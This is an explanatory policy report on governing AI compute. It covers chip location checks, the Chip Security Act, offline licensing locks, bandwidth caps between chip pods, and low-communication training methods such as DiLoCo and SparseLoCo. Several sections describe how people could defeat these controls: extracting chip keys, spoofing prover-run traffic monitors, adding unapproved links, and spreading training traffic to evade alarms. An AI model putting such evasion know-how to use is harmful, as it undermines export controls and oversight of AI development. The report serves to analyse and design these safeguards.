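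Location checks would not detect misuse of a chip that stays where it is supposed to be. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that tracking chips in real time is infeasible at scale, because they sit inside servers in opaque, many-layered installations. That objection applies less to periodic pings, which don't require continuous tracking.

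Because chips change hands, CSET recommends that a single body keep track of where each one is supposed to be and report when it is somewhere else. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, since a chipmaker that ran them would have to report its own customers.

### The Chip Security Act

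Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill covered the high-performance chips that already need export licences and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised version and compares it with the original.

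| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips have a security mechanism that can reveal diversion | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year |
| Companies must report failed checks and signs of tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Commerce Department assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if judged appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, up to two years after the assessment |

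If the Act became law this month on the March terms, the basic requirement would apply by December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030. These are deadlines, so the Commerce Department could act sooner.

The committee's definition of a "chip security mechanism" includes software and periodic on-site audits as well as hardware. The Commerce Department would choose among these and could decide that audits were enough. Rehman, a blogger who wants a treaty to pause AI development, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman also regrets that the March version makes it optional for the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Without such a record, a verifier who located a chip could not check whether it was where it should be.

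Faisal reports that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the Act's backers needed to attach it to the defence bill. The bill's December text keeps a tracking requirement, according to Shepardson and Freifeld, though negotiators may have changed the March deadlines. As of 9 December, both houses still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it.

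### Chipmakers and supporters

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that chip tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalls their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

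Nvidia's later actions fit Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States that mostly rent out GPUs ("neoclouds") must use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia is also setting up a team for national security and global intelligence, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). According to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026), the software uses signal delay and data the servers report about themselves to judge whether chips are at their authorised sites, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported, and Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date. Still, it is hard for Nvidia to argue that a requirement is infeasible while imposing a similar one on its customers.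 Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, which is the conflict of interest CSET wants to avoid.

Supporters of the Act include groups that otherwise have little in common. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, likes that companies could choose their own method. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety laws, argues that BIS must now choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous exports, many of which smugglers would divert. If officials could check where chips went, they could approve more sales. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs all three chip measures in the defence bill, wants every exported chip tagged so officials can tell which country it goes to.

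### Licences that run out

Unlike a location check, which gives investigators a lead, a lock works even if nobody finds the chip. Under offline licensing, each chip has an allowance of computing that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until the owner gets a new licence from a licensing authority. The authority signs the licence for that one chip with a private key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory. Each licence includes a random number generated by the chip, so the owner can't use it twice. The chip never needs an internet connection, because the licence is a small file that someone can carry in by hand.

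An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second, so a licence to run one at full speed for a month would allow about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size at which the former US executive order required a report, would use up nearly 20,000 such licences. The authority would see the requests and could refuse them, and smuggled chips would stop working when their last licence ran out.

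James Petrie, a researcher who has designed several of these schemes, proposed in 2024 to deliver a simple version as an update to the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts it up. Petrie estimated that existing chips could support it within a year if they already checked that their firmware was genuine and prevented older versions from being reinstalled. The H100 appears to do both.

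A stronger version has to be built into the silicon. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and describes a later design by Petrie that scatters about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks licences independently and controls some of the circuits the chip needs to work, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they take up to about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

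Starting with existing chips would be cheaper, since the H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and traffic to other chips. But engineers built them to find faults, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari considers them adequate for domestic rules with cooperative cloud companies, but the weakest of the options against an opponent.

### A second processor that enforces the rules

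A licence limits only how much a chip may calculate. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, could enforce more detailed rules. In this design, also from Petrie and colleagues, a separate "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It monitors every instruction and all the data going in and out, and blocks whatever breaks the agreed rules. It could, for example, add up the operations in a training run without counting any twice. The parties could later install new rules on the guarantee processor without replacing the chip.

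The design would send all the chip's traffic through the guarantee processor, and Ansari notes that the published work does not yet address how much this would slow the chip down. Even a modest delay could matter to buyers, because the chip's value depends on moving data quickly.

A related proposal, the Fixed Set, would give each chip a list of the few others it may connect to at high speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), combines the Fixed Set with offline licences, limits on total operations and locks on which models a chip may run. The aim is a "pause button" that would stop any training run above an agreed size. According to the paper, some of the hardware parts are not ready for use.

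| Control | What exists | What designers must add | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by ping | Secret keys on recent chips; demonstrations on H100s | Landmark servers and a register of chips | The March version of the Act allows a year |
| Licences in firmware | Firmware checks on chips such as the H100 | Licensing software and an authority to sign licences | About a year |
| Licences in silicon | Designs on paper | Security blocks throughout the chip | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread |
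| FlexHEG | Designs on paper; open-source security processors | Guarantee processor and tamper-proof enclosure | The same |

The longer estimates, which Ansari cites from Aarne and colleagues, assume that leading chip firms do the work. If those firms started now, the first chips would appear between mid-2028 and the end of 2030 and become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

### When the owner has the chip in hand

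All these controls have to work inside a machine that may belong to the person they restrain. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access may be able to extract the chip's secret key. Another device at the approved address could then use the key to impersonate the chip, which would pass the location check even after leaving the country. In October 2025, academic researchers reported that they had extracted the identity keys of Intel server processors using an attack called TEE.fail and less than $1,000 of equipment.

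Tee and Happel suggest identifying a GPU by the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves in each one, which, unlike a cryptographic key, an attacker cannot copy. In small tests their method recognised GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy. It is not yet clear whether it can distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model as they heat up and age.

Both kinds of built-in lock also have weaknesses. Scattered security blocks give an attacker no single target, but all of them lie exposed on the chip's surface. A FlexHEG enclosure is easier to harden, but an attacker who gets through it has defeated the whole system. For both designs, it matters whether the attacker has to repeat the work on every chip. A chip that normally costs $30,000 carries a black-market premium of $15,000 to $30,000, which has to cover all the costs of smuggling, including removing the lock. An attack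 that took a laboratory a week per chip would probably make smuggling unprofitable, but exploiting a firmware flaw that worked on every chip would cost almost nothing per chip.

States have laboratories and plenty of time to work on breaking a chip's protections. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists resistance to well-funded attackers, possibly up to the level of states, among the problems that still need research. Ansari thinks that complete tamper-proofing is the wrong standard and proposes tamper evidence, like the seals that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors put on nuclear equipment. A state can break such a seal, but the inspectors will see that it has. This works for a treaty under which inspectors return to the same racks, but not for smuggled chips, which no inspector will see again. Export controls therefore need locks that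 resist tampering.

Nobody can add security blocks or an enclosure to the millions of chips already in use, many of which will stay useful for years. A firmware update could add a lock to some of them, but owners whose chips work without a licence have little reason to install the update, and smugglers have none. Locks would therefore become important only gradually, as new chips outnumbered and outperformed the old ones.

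### Is a remote lock a backdoor?

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator called in Nvidia over the H20 chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press report in which the regulator said American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The regulator published no evidence. The suspicion was not far-fetched, because American researchers had been proposing such features for more than a year and the Chip Security Act was already before Congress.

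Nvidia denied the charge and opposed such features in general. Its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit any backdoor, meaning a hidden or reserved way into a system, and that customers would stop trusting American hardware. He cited the Clipper chip as a precedent. This American encryption device of the 1990s let the government read messages, and researchers soon found flaws in it.

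The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Clipper chip held keys for decrypting other people's messages, while a location check reads no data. Under the Act, companies would keep the location records and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group adds that nobody should read the Act as requiring kill switches. This is a convincing defence of location checks, because a signed reply reveals only which chip sent it and how quickly. But the privacy argument relies on companies holding the data, and CSET would put a third party in charge of the servers because it doesn't want to depend on the companies.

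The objection is much stronger against locks. Whoever signs the licences can eventually stop every chip that depends on them, including those in foreign hospitals, banks and armed forces. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the signer could both watch its customers and cut them off, without having to intercept a shipment. If the signer were the US government, other countries would have a strong reason to buy from Huawei. A government could also use this power at home against a company or university it disliked.

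The danger of a stolen key depends on the design. If chips are built to accept a shutdown command, a thief with the right key can turn them all off at once. Offline licensing has no such command. A thief could issue licences to smugglers, but could stop the chips only by preventing the authority from issuing new licences. Owners would then have until their current licences ran out to respond. Longer licences make the system safer for honest owners but weaker as a control, because smuggled chips also keep working longer.

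### Open designs and shared keys

One of the two main answers from proponents of locks is to publish the design, so that engineers in any country can look for backdoors. For the guarantee processor, Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Buyers would still have to confirm that the finished chip matches the published plans by taking samples apart under a microscope. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also recommends protecting the owner's data and trade secrets from leaks. This matters most for FlexHEG, because its guarantee processor has access to everything that enters and leaves the chip.

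The other answer is to divide the signing power among several parties. If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* parties, any *k* of them can keep the chips running, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can stop the chips by refusing to sign. With five governments and a threshold of three, it takes three to grant a licence and three to block one. Requiring all five signatures would give each government its own off-switch, while requiring only one would let any government license its own chips without limit. Under any threshold, enough governments acting together can still switch the chips off, but a middle value prevents any one of them from doing so alone.

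The United States is unlikely to want to share that decision with China when it uses the locks to enforce export controls. It might have to under a treaty between the two, since neither would let the other alone control locks on its data centres. The locks would also cover only chips whose makers agreed to build them in. Today only a few companies would have to agree, and most of them are within reach of American law. Ansari warns that the industry may become less concentrated in roughly the time it would take to develop the hardware and get it into widespread use.

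## Limiting the links between chips

Locks inside chips will spread only as fast as new chips replace old ones. An interconnect limit, which caps the data rate between nodes, could start sooner because a data centre can change its network without replacing its chips.

### What copies of a model send one another

A leading model is too big for one chip, so engineers split each copy across a group of about ten to a few hundred chips. The chips in a group exchange data constantly during both training and inference, because each holds only part of the model. An interconnect limit does not restrict the links within a group.

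Copies of a model have to exchange data at every step of training to combine their gradients, but during inference each copy answers its own questions and needs no data from the others.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, work out the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes for each weight, the gradient comes to:

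671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.342 TB per step

Each node sends about this much and receives about as much back. If a step takes ten seconds, that is 134 GB per second in each direction. For inference, they assume a node of 72 GPUs that each process 10,000 tokens a second, which is near the top of the measured range. At two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB per second

Training therefore needs over 90,000 times as much traffic between nodes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a cap of 1 MB per second. At that rate, a single exchange of R1's gradients would take 1.34 million seconds, or about 15 and a half days. A training run needs thousands of exchanges, and even 1,000 would take more than 40 years. The inference node in the example would also go slightly over the cap at full speed, so its operator would have to compress the text or ask for a higher limit.

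### The 2022 threshold and the chips built to fit it

The United States has already used export controls to try to limit the links between chips. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 for processing speed and could exchange 600 GB per second or more with other chips, counting both directions. Nvidia's A100 exchanged exactly 600. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which exchanged 400, and then the H800, a version of the H100 with links of 400 GB per second instead of 900. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-rate criterion, and both chips then needed a licence because of their processing speed alone.

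By then Chinese companies had bought many H800s. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3, the model from which it later made R1. The slower links were a handicap inside each server of eight chips, so DeepSeek's engineers avoided the method of splitting a model that puts the most traffic on those links. The network between servers, which the American rule did not cover, was slower still and also held training back. DeepSeek gave each chip its own 400-gigabit network card, which carries 50 GB per second. The engineers also limited each token's data to at most four servers and scheduled transfers to run while the chips were calculating. V3 came out in December 2024 and was among the best open-weight models of its time.

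DeepSeek's success shows that engineers can work around links that run at half speed. It is little evidence of whether they could work around the later proposals, which would set much lower limits, and on different links. A cap of 1 MB per second is 400,000 times lower than the data rate of an H800's links, and it would apply between nodes, where a rate of 50 GB per second for each chip already constrained DeepSeek.

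The 2022 threshold determined which chips Nvidia could sell and had no further effect after the sale. The interconnect limits in the later proposals would govern how people connect chips they already own, and the parties to an agreement could change or lift those limits. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) similarly distinguishes export controls, which limit a chip permanently, from controls that let it run AI at full speed and slow it only when necessary.

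### Fixed sets and pods

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND introduced the Fixed Set in January 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, their paper's subtitle refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from export controls. In other words, a chip that could not join a large cluster might be safe to sell in places where an ordinary chip would not be.

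*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a design in which chips come assembled in a pod, with fast connections inside it and very slow links to the outside. A security component in the hardware checks for altered firmware or added chips and disables the pod if it finds either. This would make repairs awkward, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and the pod would have to recognise a legitimate replacement.

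The same paper describes a version in which a regulator could later raise or lower the cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect, and exchanges data with no more than an authorised number of chips. One way to enforce the cap is to encrypt everything a chip sends to other chips and give out the keys only for approved connections. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic to its host computer, but encrypting the direct links between GPUs would probably require more of them.

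Both versions have a weakness that licences do not, because an attacker might be able to join two pods by compromising only a few devices that could carry data between them. To run unlicensed chips, an attacker would have to defeat the lock on every chip.

Ansari notes that the bandwidth restriction in Fixed Set does not exist yet, and that nobody has published a quantitative analysis of which limits would stop frontier training but permit other legitimate supercomputing. Weather models, for example, run on many nodes that must exchange results, so a cap designed around chatbots could make them unusable.

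*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adapted the idea to chips already in use by putting the limit in the networking equipment. A pod of 128 chips would keep its fast internal links, but special equipment at its edge would have a physical switch between an ordinary 400-gigabit connection and a very slow one. Inspectors and security cameras could confirm the switch's position without seeing any code, weights or data. The verifier would also have to check the cables and might enclose each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, since a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for some kinds of training.

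The limit is easy to lift if large training runs become safe or a country leaves the treaty. But a country could lift it just as easily to break the treaty openly. Scher and Thiergart compare this with the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran. They add that locks built into chips would also not last for decades against a country making its own unregulated chips.

### How low the cap should be

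Scher and Thiergart based their example on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Its gradients come to about 810 GB, and Meta's chips completed a training step every 6.2 seconds, so each pod would need 131 GB per second in each direction. For inference, they scaled up Meta's published speeds and got 85 KB of text per second. On these figures, training needs 1.5 million times as much traffic as inference.

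Scher and Thiergart then allowed for low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips exchange updates rarely. Published research suggested that developers could make these exchanges about 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which would reduce the bandwidth required to 13.1 MB per second. That is about 150 times what inference needs, down from the original 1.5 million times. To make even this kind of training about 100 times slower, they proposed a cap of 125 KB (one megabit) per second, which is less than 1.5 times what inference needs. They offered this number only as an illustration.

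Their calculation also assumes that pods exchange gradients. Developers can instead divide a model's layers among pods, which pass intermediate results from one to the next. For the Llama model, each token's intermediate result is a list of 16,384 numbers, thousands of times larger than the token. A full analysis would have to include this traffic, which is still large.

Others have proposed very different caps. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* starts from the 480 trillion tokens of text that Google processed each month. Spread over the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, that is roughly 20 KB per second of input for a rack of 100. The essay proposes a cap of 100 KB per second in each direction, on the expectation that output will be smaller than input. But not all of Google's chips serve customers, so a busy inference rack would need more than the average.

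*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the AI verification company Lucid Computing, proposes the highest cap, 125 MB per second for each pod of 72 GPUs. The cap is higher because newer chips process text much faster and because Lucid allows for customers who send many images, which could take 30 to 60 MB per second.

| Proposal | Chips behind one cap | Cap | One exchange of R1's gradients |
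|---|---|---|---|
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* | About 100 | 100 KB/s | 155 days |
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 125 KB/s | 124 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2, in their test | 1 MB/s | 15.5 days |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 125 MB/s | 3 hours |

Lucid's cap alone would be a weak barrier to low-communication training, because each exchange would take only three hours, so the design adds two more barriers. Each pod has only enough memory to serve today's largest models, which Lucid assumes have about 6 trillion weights. Training one copy of a model ten times that size would take the memory of at least 36 pods. A router also sends each incoming request to a random pod, so a pod that holds one part of a model cannot reliably pass its results to the pod that holds the next part.

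Lucid estimates that training such a model under these rules would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as normal. It used an AI research tool to produce the estimate. The company had not yet built the system or let anyone attack it. It accepts that the design gives weaker assurance for models smaller than today's largest.

The main drawback for developers would be that pods could only run inference. If a task required searching the web or running a program, a computer outside the pod would have to do that step and send the result back as a new request. AI agents take such steps constantly, so their developers would have to rebuild part of their software.

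### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a limit on real hardware and published the results in July 2026. Aaron Scher supervised the project, so it is not an independent check of his 2024 proposal. The two researchers rented two Microsoft cloud nodes, each with two Nvidia A100s. An ordinary 100-gigabit network link connected the nodes and could carry up to 12.5 GB per second.

They ran both forbidden and permitted work on this small cluster. The forbidden work was training two language models across both nodes, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a smaller Mixtral model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The permitted work was answering text questions with a 70-billion-parameter Llama and generating images of about a million pixels and five-second videos. They included images and video because these files are much larger than text and might have exceeded a limit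 that suited chatbots.

A small program on each node counted the bytes and packets that passed through the network port. It recorded the counts every 15 seconds, and the researchers mostly looked at five-minute averages.

| Work | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 to 3 GB/s, continuously |
| Low-communication training | None for long periods, then bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
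| Image generation | Bursts of up to about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Under 1 MB/s, with longer gaps than for images |
| Text answers | About 10 KB/s on average |

Video turned out to be easier than images. A video takes so long to compute that the node rarely has one to send.

From these results, the researchers chose a threshold of 1 MB per second. They added a second alarm for any node that sent more than 2 GB in an hour, because total volume is a more reliable signal than a momentary rate. Both limits are well above what text needs but leave less room for images. The image test reached 700 KB per second with only one request every two seconds, and an hour at that rate would send about 2.5 GB, enough to set off the volume alarm. A node with 72 newer GPUs could generate many more images than a node with two A100s, so the limit would have to depend on the size of the node and the kind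 of service.

The low-communication run was an attempt to beat the limit with DiLoCo, a method in which each node trains by itself for many steps, here 500, before the nodes average their results. This cut total traffic between the nodes from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The run still set off the alarm, because each exchange produced a burst of traffic far above anything in the inference tests.

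That result depends on somebody responding to the alarm. If the network had only capped traffic at 1 MB per second, the 100 GB would have taken about 28 hours to transfer, a tolerable delay. The 10 TB of the ordinary run would have taken almost four months. A cap without an alarm might therefore fail to prevent low-communication training of a model this small. It would work better against large models, because the size of each exchange grows with the number of weights.

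The researchers also drafted an inspection procedure. The verifier proposes a default limit of between 1 and 10 megabits per second (0.125 to 1.25 MB per second). A prover whose service needs more can present evidence and negotiate. The prover then installs the verifier's monitoring program on every node, and the verifier reads the results on a live display or in regular reports. The traffic can stay encrypted, because the program measures only its volume. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that installing simple monitors and limiters would take a few person-weeks of engineering. A company could adopt the system voluntarily, and a regulator could make it compulsory later.

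### Who controls the meter

In the test, the monitoring program ran on the prover's own computers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" because whoever controls the computer can change the numbers it reports. They consider it suitable for building confidence within one country and do not claim it would stop a state. For stronger assurance, they suggest security hardware that signs the measurements. The prover would also have to show that the monitor covers every link. The one in the test covered only the main network port and the connections inside each node.

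A limiter in separate hardware would solve part of this problem. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026 the engineering company Amodo built a prototype that limits the data rate of individual trays, the drawers of a server rack that each hold a few chips. The prototype uses data processing units (DPUs). Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, which covers a separate project, describes DPUs as programmable network processors that sit between a server's network card and its main processor. The DPU Amodo used in that project has 16 processor cores and its own memory, so it can work without relying on the server.

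If a verifier controlled the DPU, the prover could no longer falsify the count by changing software on the server. The prover might still run a cable around the DPU, hide a radio in the server or tamper with the DPU, so the verifier would also need cameras, seals and inspections. Amodo says the links between racks in current AI data centres run at 100 to 800 gigabits per second. A cap of 1 MB per second would reduce a 400-gigabit link to one fifty-thousandth of its capacity, so a prover who wanted to cheat would gain a great deal from an unapproved second link.

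*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that, with a year's preparation, governments could either install secure bandwidth limiters or take the cruder option of replacing the fast cables between racks with ordinary ones.

### Loading a model

Before a node can run a model, it has to receive the model's weights, and that transfer exceeds every proposed cap except perhaps Lucid's. Even in the small test, loading a model made traffic spike well above 1 MB per second. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap, a pod would need about 75 days to load Llama 3.1 405B.

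Scher and Thiergart would let the switch open from time to time, for example once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest judging total traffic over a longer period, allowing rare bursts, or loading weights from a server that the verifier trusts. The server would check that the file is an approved model before passing it on. They consider loading a minor problem, partly because it sends data in only one direction, whereas nodes that train together must both send and receive.

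The trusted server is the safest of these options. If the link simply opens on schedule, the prover can use that time for any large transfer, including an exchange of gradients. Opening the link once every two days would still make ordinary training, which needs an exchange every few seconds, unworkable, but it would hinder low-communication training much less.

### Reinforcement learning and partial fine-tuning

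Training differs most clearly from inference in pretraining, where a model learns from a huge body of text and the training software adjusts all the model's weights at every step. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1.

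Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating the attempts, which is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that limits on traffic may therefore hardly slow this kind of training, especially if a developer has a few per cent of its chips at a site unknown to the verifier. Its author would be confident of a substantial slowdown only if verifiers could also account for more than 95 per cent of the computing on the declared servers, erase the servers' memory every few minutes, or recompute enough of the answers to leave almost no room for hidden data. The author first doubted that any of these measures could be ready at short notice, but later added that they probably could.

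A cap would still hinder reinforcement learning. The attempts are text and fit under the cap, but the nodes that generate them need the updated weights. According to the essay, developers currently send out new weights every few minutes. For a model of R1's size, one update at 1 MB per second would take 15.5 days at two bytes per weight, or nearly eight days at one byte. The effect of a cap therefore depends on how far developers can shrink the updates and how long they can use old weights before training suffers. According to the essay, the prospects for developers are good on both counts, but this view relies on estimates from published research, not traffic measurements. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning either. They say the limits may not work against it and leave the question to later research.

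They give the same warning about LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added numbers while leaving the original weights unchanged. If there were a thousandth as many added numbers as weights in R1, each exchange would be 1.3 GB and take about 22 minutes at 1 MB per second. That would still slow down a run that normally takes a step every ten seconds, but a developer who exchanged updates only occasionally could tolerate the delay. Because LoRA adapts an existing model, it may not break a ban on training new large models, but it could break a ban on making existing models more dangerous.

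Sarbakysh and Moskvin are less worried by the objection that a cheat could accept the slow links and train for longer. They reply that a sensible limit would slow training by a factor of roughly 100, and few developers would wait a century for a model that normally takes a year. The objection is stronger if training slows by a factor of only five or ten, so it matters a great deal how little communication training needs.

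### Training inside a single pod

An interconnect limit does not stop training that fits inside one pod. A pod of 128 H100s running at full 8-bit speed without a break would need about 12.5 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in the former US executive order. A single pod is therefore too slow to train a frontier model, but it could train a model as large as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, within weeks. A data centre with hundreds of pods could train hundreds of such models at once. Researchers test many new ideas on small models first, so a developer under an interconnect limit could keep improving its methods and apply them once the limit ended.

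Smaller pods would leave less room for this, but they would restrict which models customers could run. Eight H100s, for example, do not have enough memory to run Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per weight. Scher and Thiergart mention that if an agreement forbids running very large models, a verifier could exploit this limit by allowing pods of only four chips.

The measurement is also coarse, because a data centre that runs an approved model produces much the same traffic as one that runs a forbidden model of similar size. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which discusses what the United States and China might agree to, argues that knowing the split between training and inference is not enough to rule out secret development. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that limits cannot distinguish one model's inference from another's, and propose combining them with reports from the chips and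 other ways of classifying the chips' work.

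## Training that needs slower links or fewer chips

An interconnect limit works because copies of a model exchange far more data in training than in inference. A compute threshold, which applies a rule to every training run above a given number of operations, works because the abilities that worry regulators take a great deal of computing to create. Researchers are weakening both assumptions, mostly for reasons unrelated to evading controls. Some want to pool chips whose owners could never afford a large cluster, and others want to get round electricity shortages. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an Epoch AI illustration in which 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 km of fibre, share a 10-gigawatt load so that no single site has to supply all the power.

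### Training apart, then averaging

The best-known method of low-communication training comes from Google DeepMind, in *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). Every group of chips starts with the same copy of the model, whose weights form a long list, θ. Group *r* trains alone for *H* steps on its own share of the text and ends with slightly different weights, θ<sub>r</sub>. It works out how far it has moved, Δ<sub>r</sub> = θ − θ<sub>r</sub>, and shares the result. The groups then average these changes and apply them to the weights they started from:

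new θ = θ − α × (average of all the Δ<sub>r</sub>)

If α is 1, the new weights are the average of the groups' weights. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. Every group then starts the next round from the new θ.

In ordinary training the groups exchange data at every step. With DiLoCo they exchange it once every *H* steps, so a run of *T* steps needs *T* ÷ *H* exchanges. A run of 100,000 steps with *H* = 500 needs only 200 exchanges, each as big as before. For DeepSeek-R1, with a step every ten seconds, the average traffic would fall from 134 GB per second to 268 MB per second, which is still 268 times the cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested.

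Douillard and colleagues trained a model on a public collection of web text using eight groups of chips. It was as good as a model from ordinary training, with 500 times less communication between groups. The method works less well at larger scales, because the copies of the model drift apart when groups train alone. Rahman compares this to two people walking down parallel valleys with a hill between them, where the average of their positions may be on the hill.

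Rahman fits the published experiments with a formula for the share of computing that remains useful, 1 − *a* × log<sub>10</sub>(*H*), where *H* is the number of steps between exchanges and *a* is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion weights. Exchanging every 50 steps therefore wastes about 9 per cent of the computing, and exchanging every 500 steps wastes only another 5 points. The number of groups matters much more. In Rahman's larger scenarios, averaging over many groups leaves between 15 and 90 per cent of the computing useful. The loss shrinks as models grow, a relationship Rahman takes from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025).

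### Smaller exchanges and no waiting

Later methods reduce the size of each exchange and the time the chips spend waiting for it. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), the groups exchange one part of the model at a time and keep training meanwhile. This spreads out the traffic, making it harder to detect with monitors that look for bursts. Decoupled DiLoCo, a 2026 version from Google, does the averaging once enough groups have reported, without waiting for the slowest. A run can therefore survive the loss of some groups and can mix different kinds of chip.

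SparseLoCo, a third descendant, sends only the largest changes. It divides the list of changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps the 64 biggest in each. Each of these takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

This makes the exchange about 146 times smaller. Each group stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so little is permanently lost.

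### The largest run over the internet

The largest documented run of this kind used SparseLoCo. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens by contributors who could join and leave freely. Each contributor was expected to supply at least eight Nvidia B200s. The system used the work of at most 20 contributors in any round and 16.9 on average, or about 135 chips if each supplied the minimum. Contributors trained for 20 minutes, which covered 30 steps, and then spent about 70 seconds on the exchange, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. At that pace the run would have taken roughly 80 days.

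| Run | Published | Weights | Chips | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, over the internet | December 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Covenant-72B, over the internet | March 2026 | 72 billion | About 135 B200s on average | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Pluralis-8B, over the internet | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
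| GPT-5, in data centres | August 2025 | Not published | Not published | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> (Epoch AI's estimate) |

The operation counts for INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are calculated with the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. GPT-5, which came out seven months before Covenant-72B, took about 140 times as much computing. The record amount of computing for a training run over the internet grew eightfold in the 15 months after INTELLECT-1. According to Ansari, the computing used in frontier training doubles about every six months, so it would have grown nearly sixfold in that time. The gap is therefore closing slowly, if at all.

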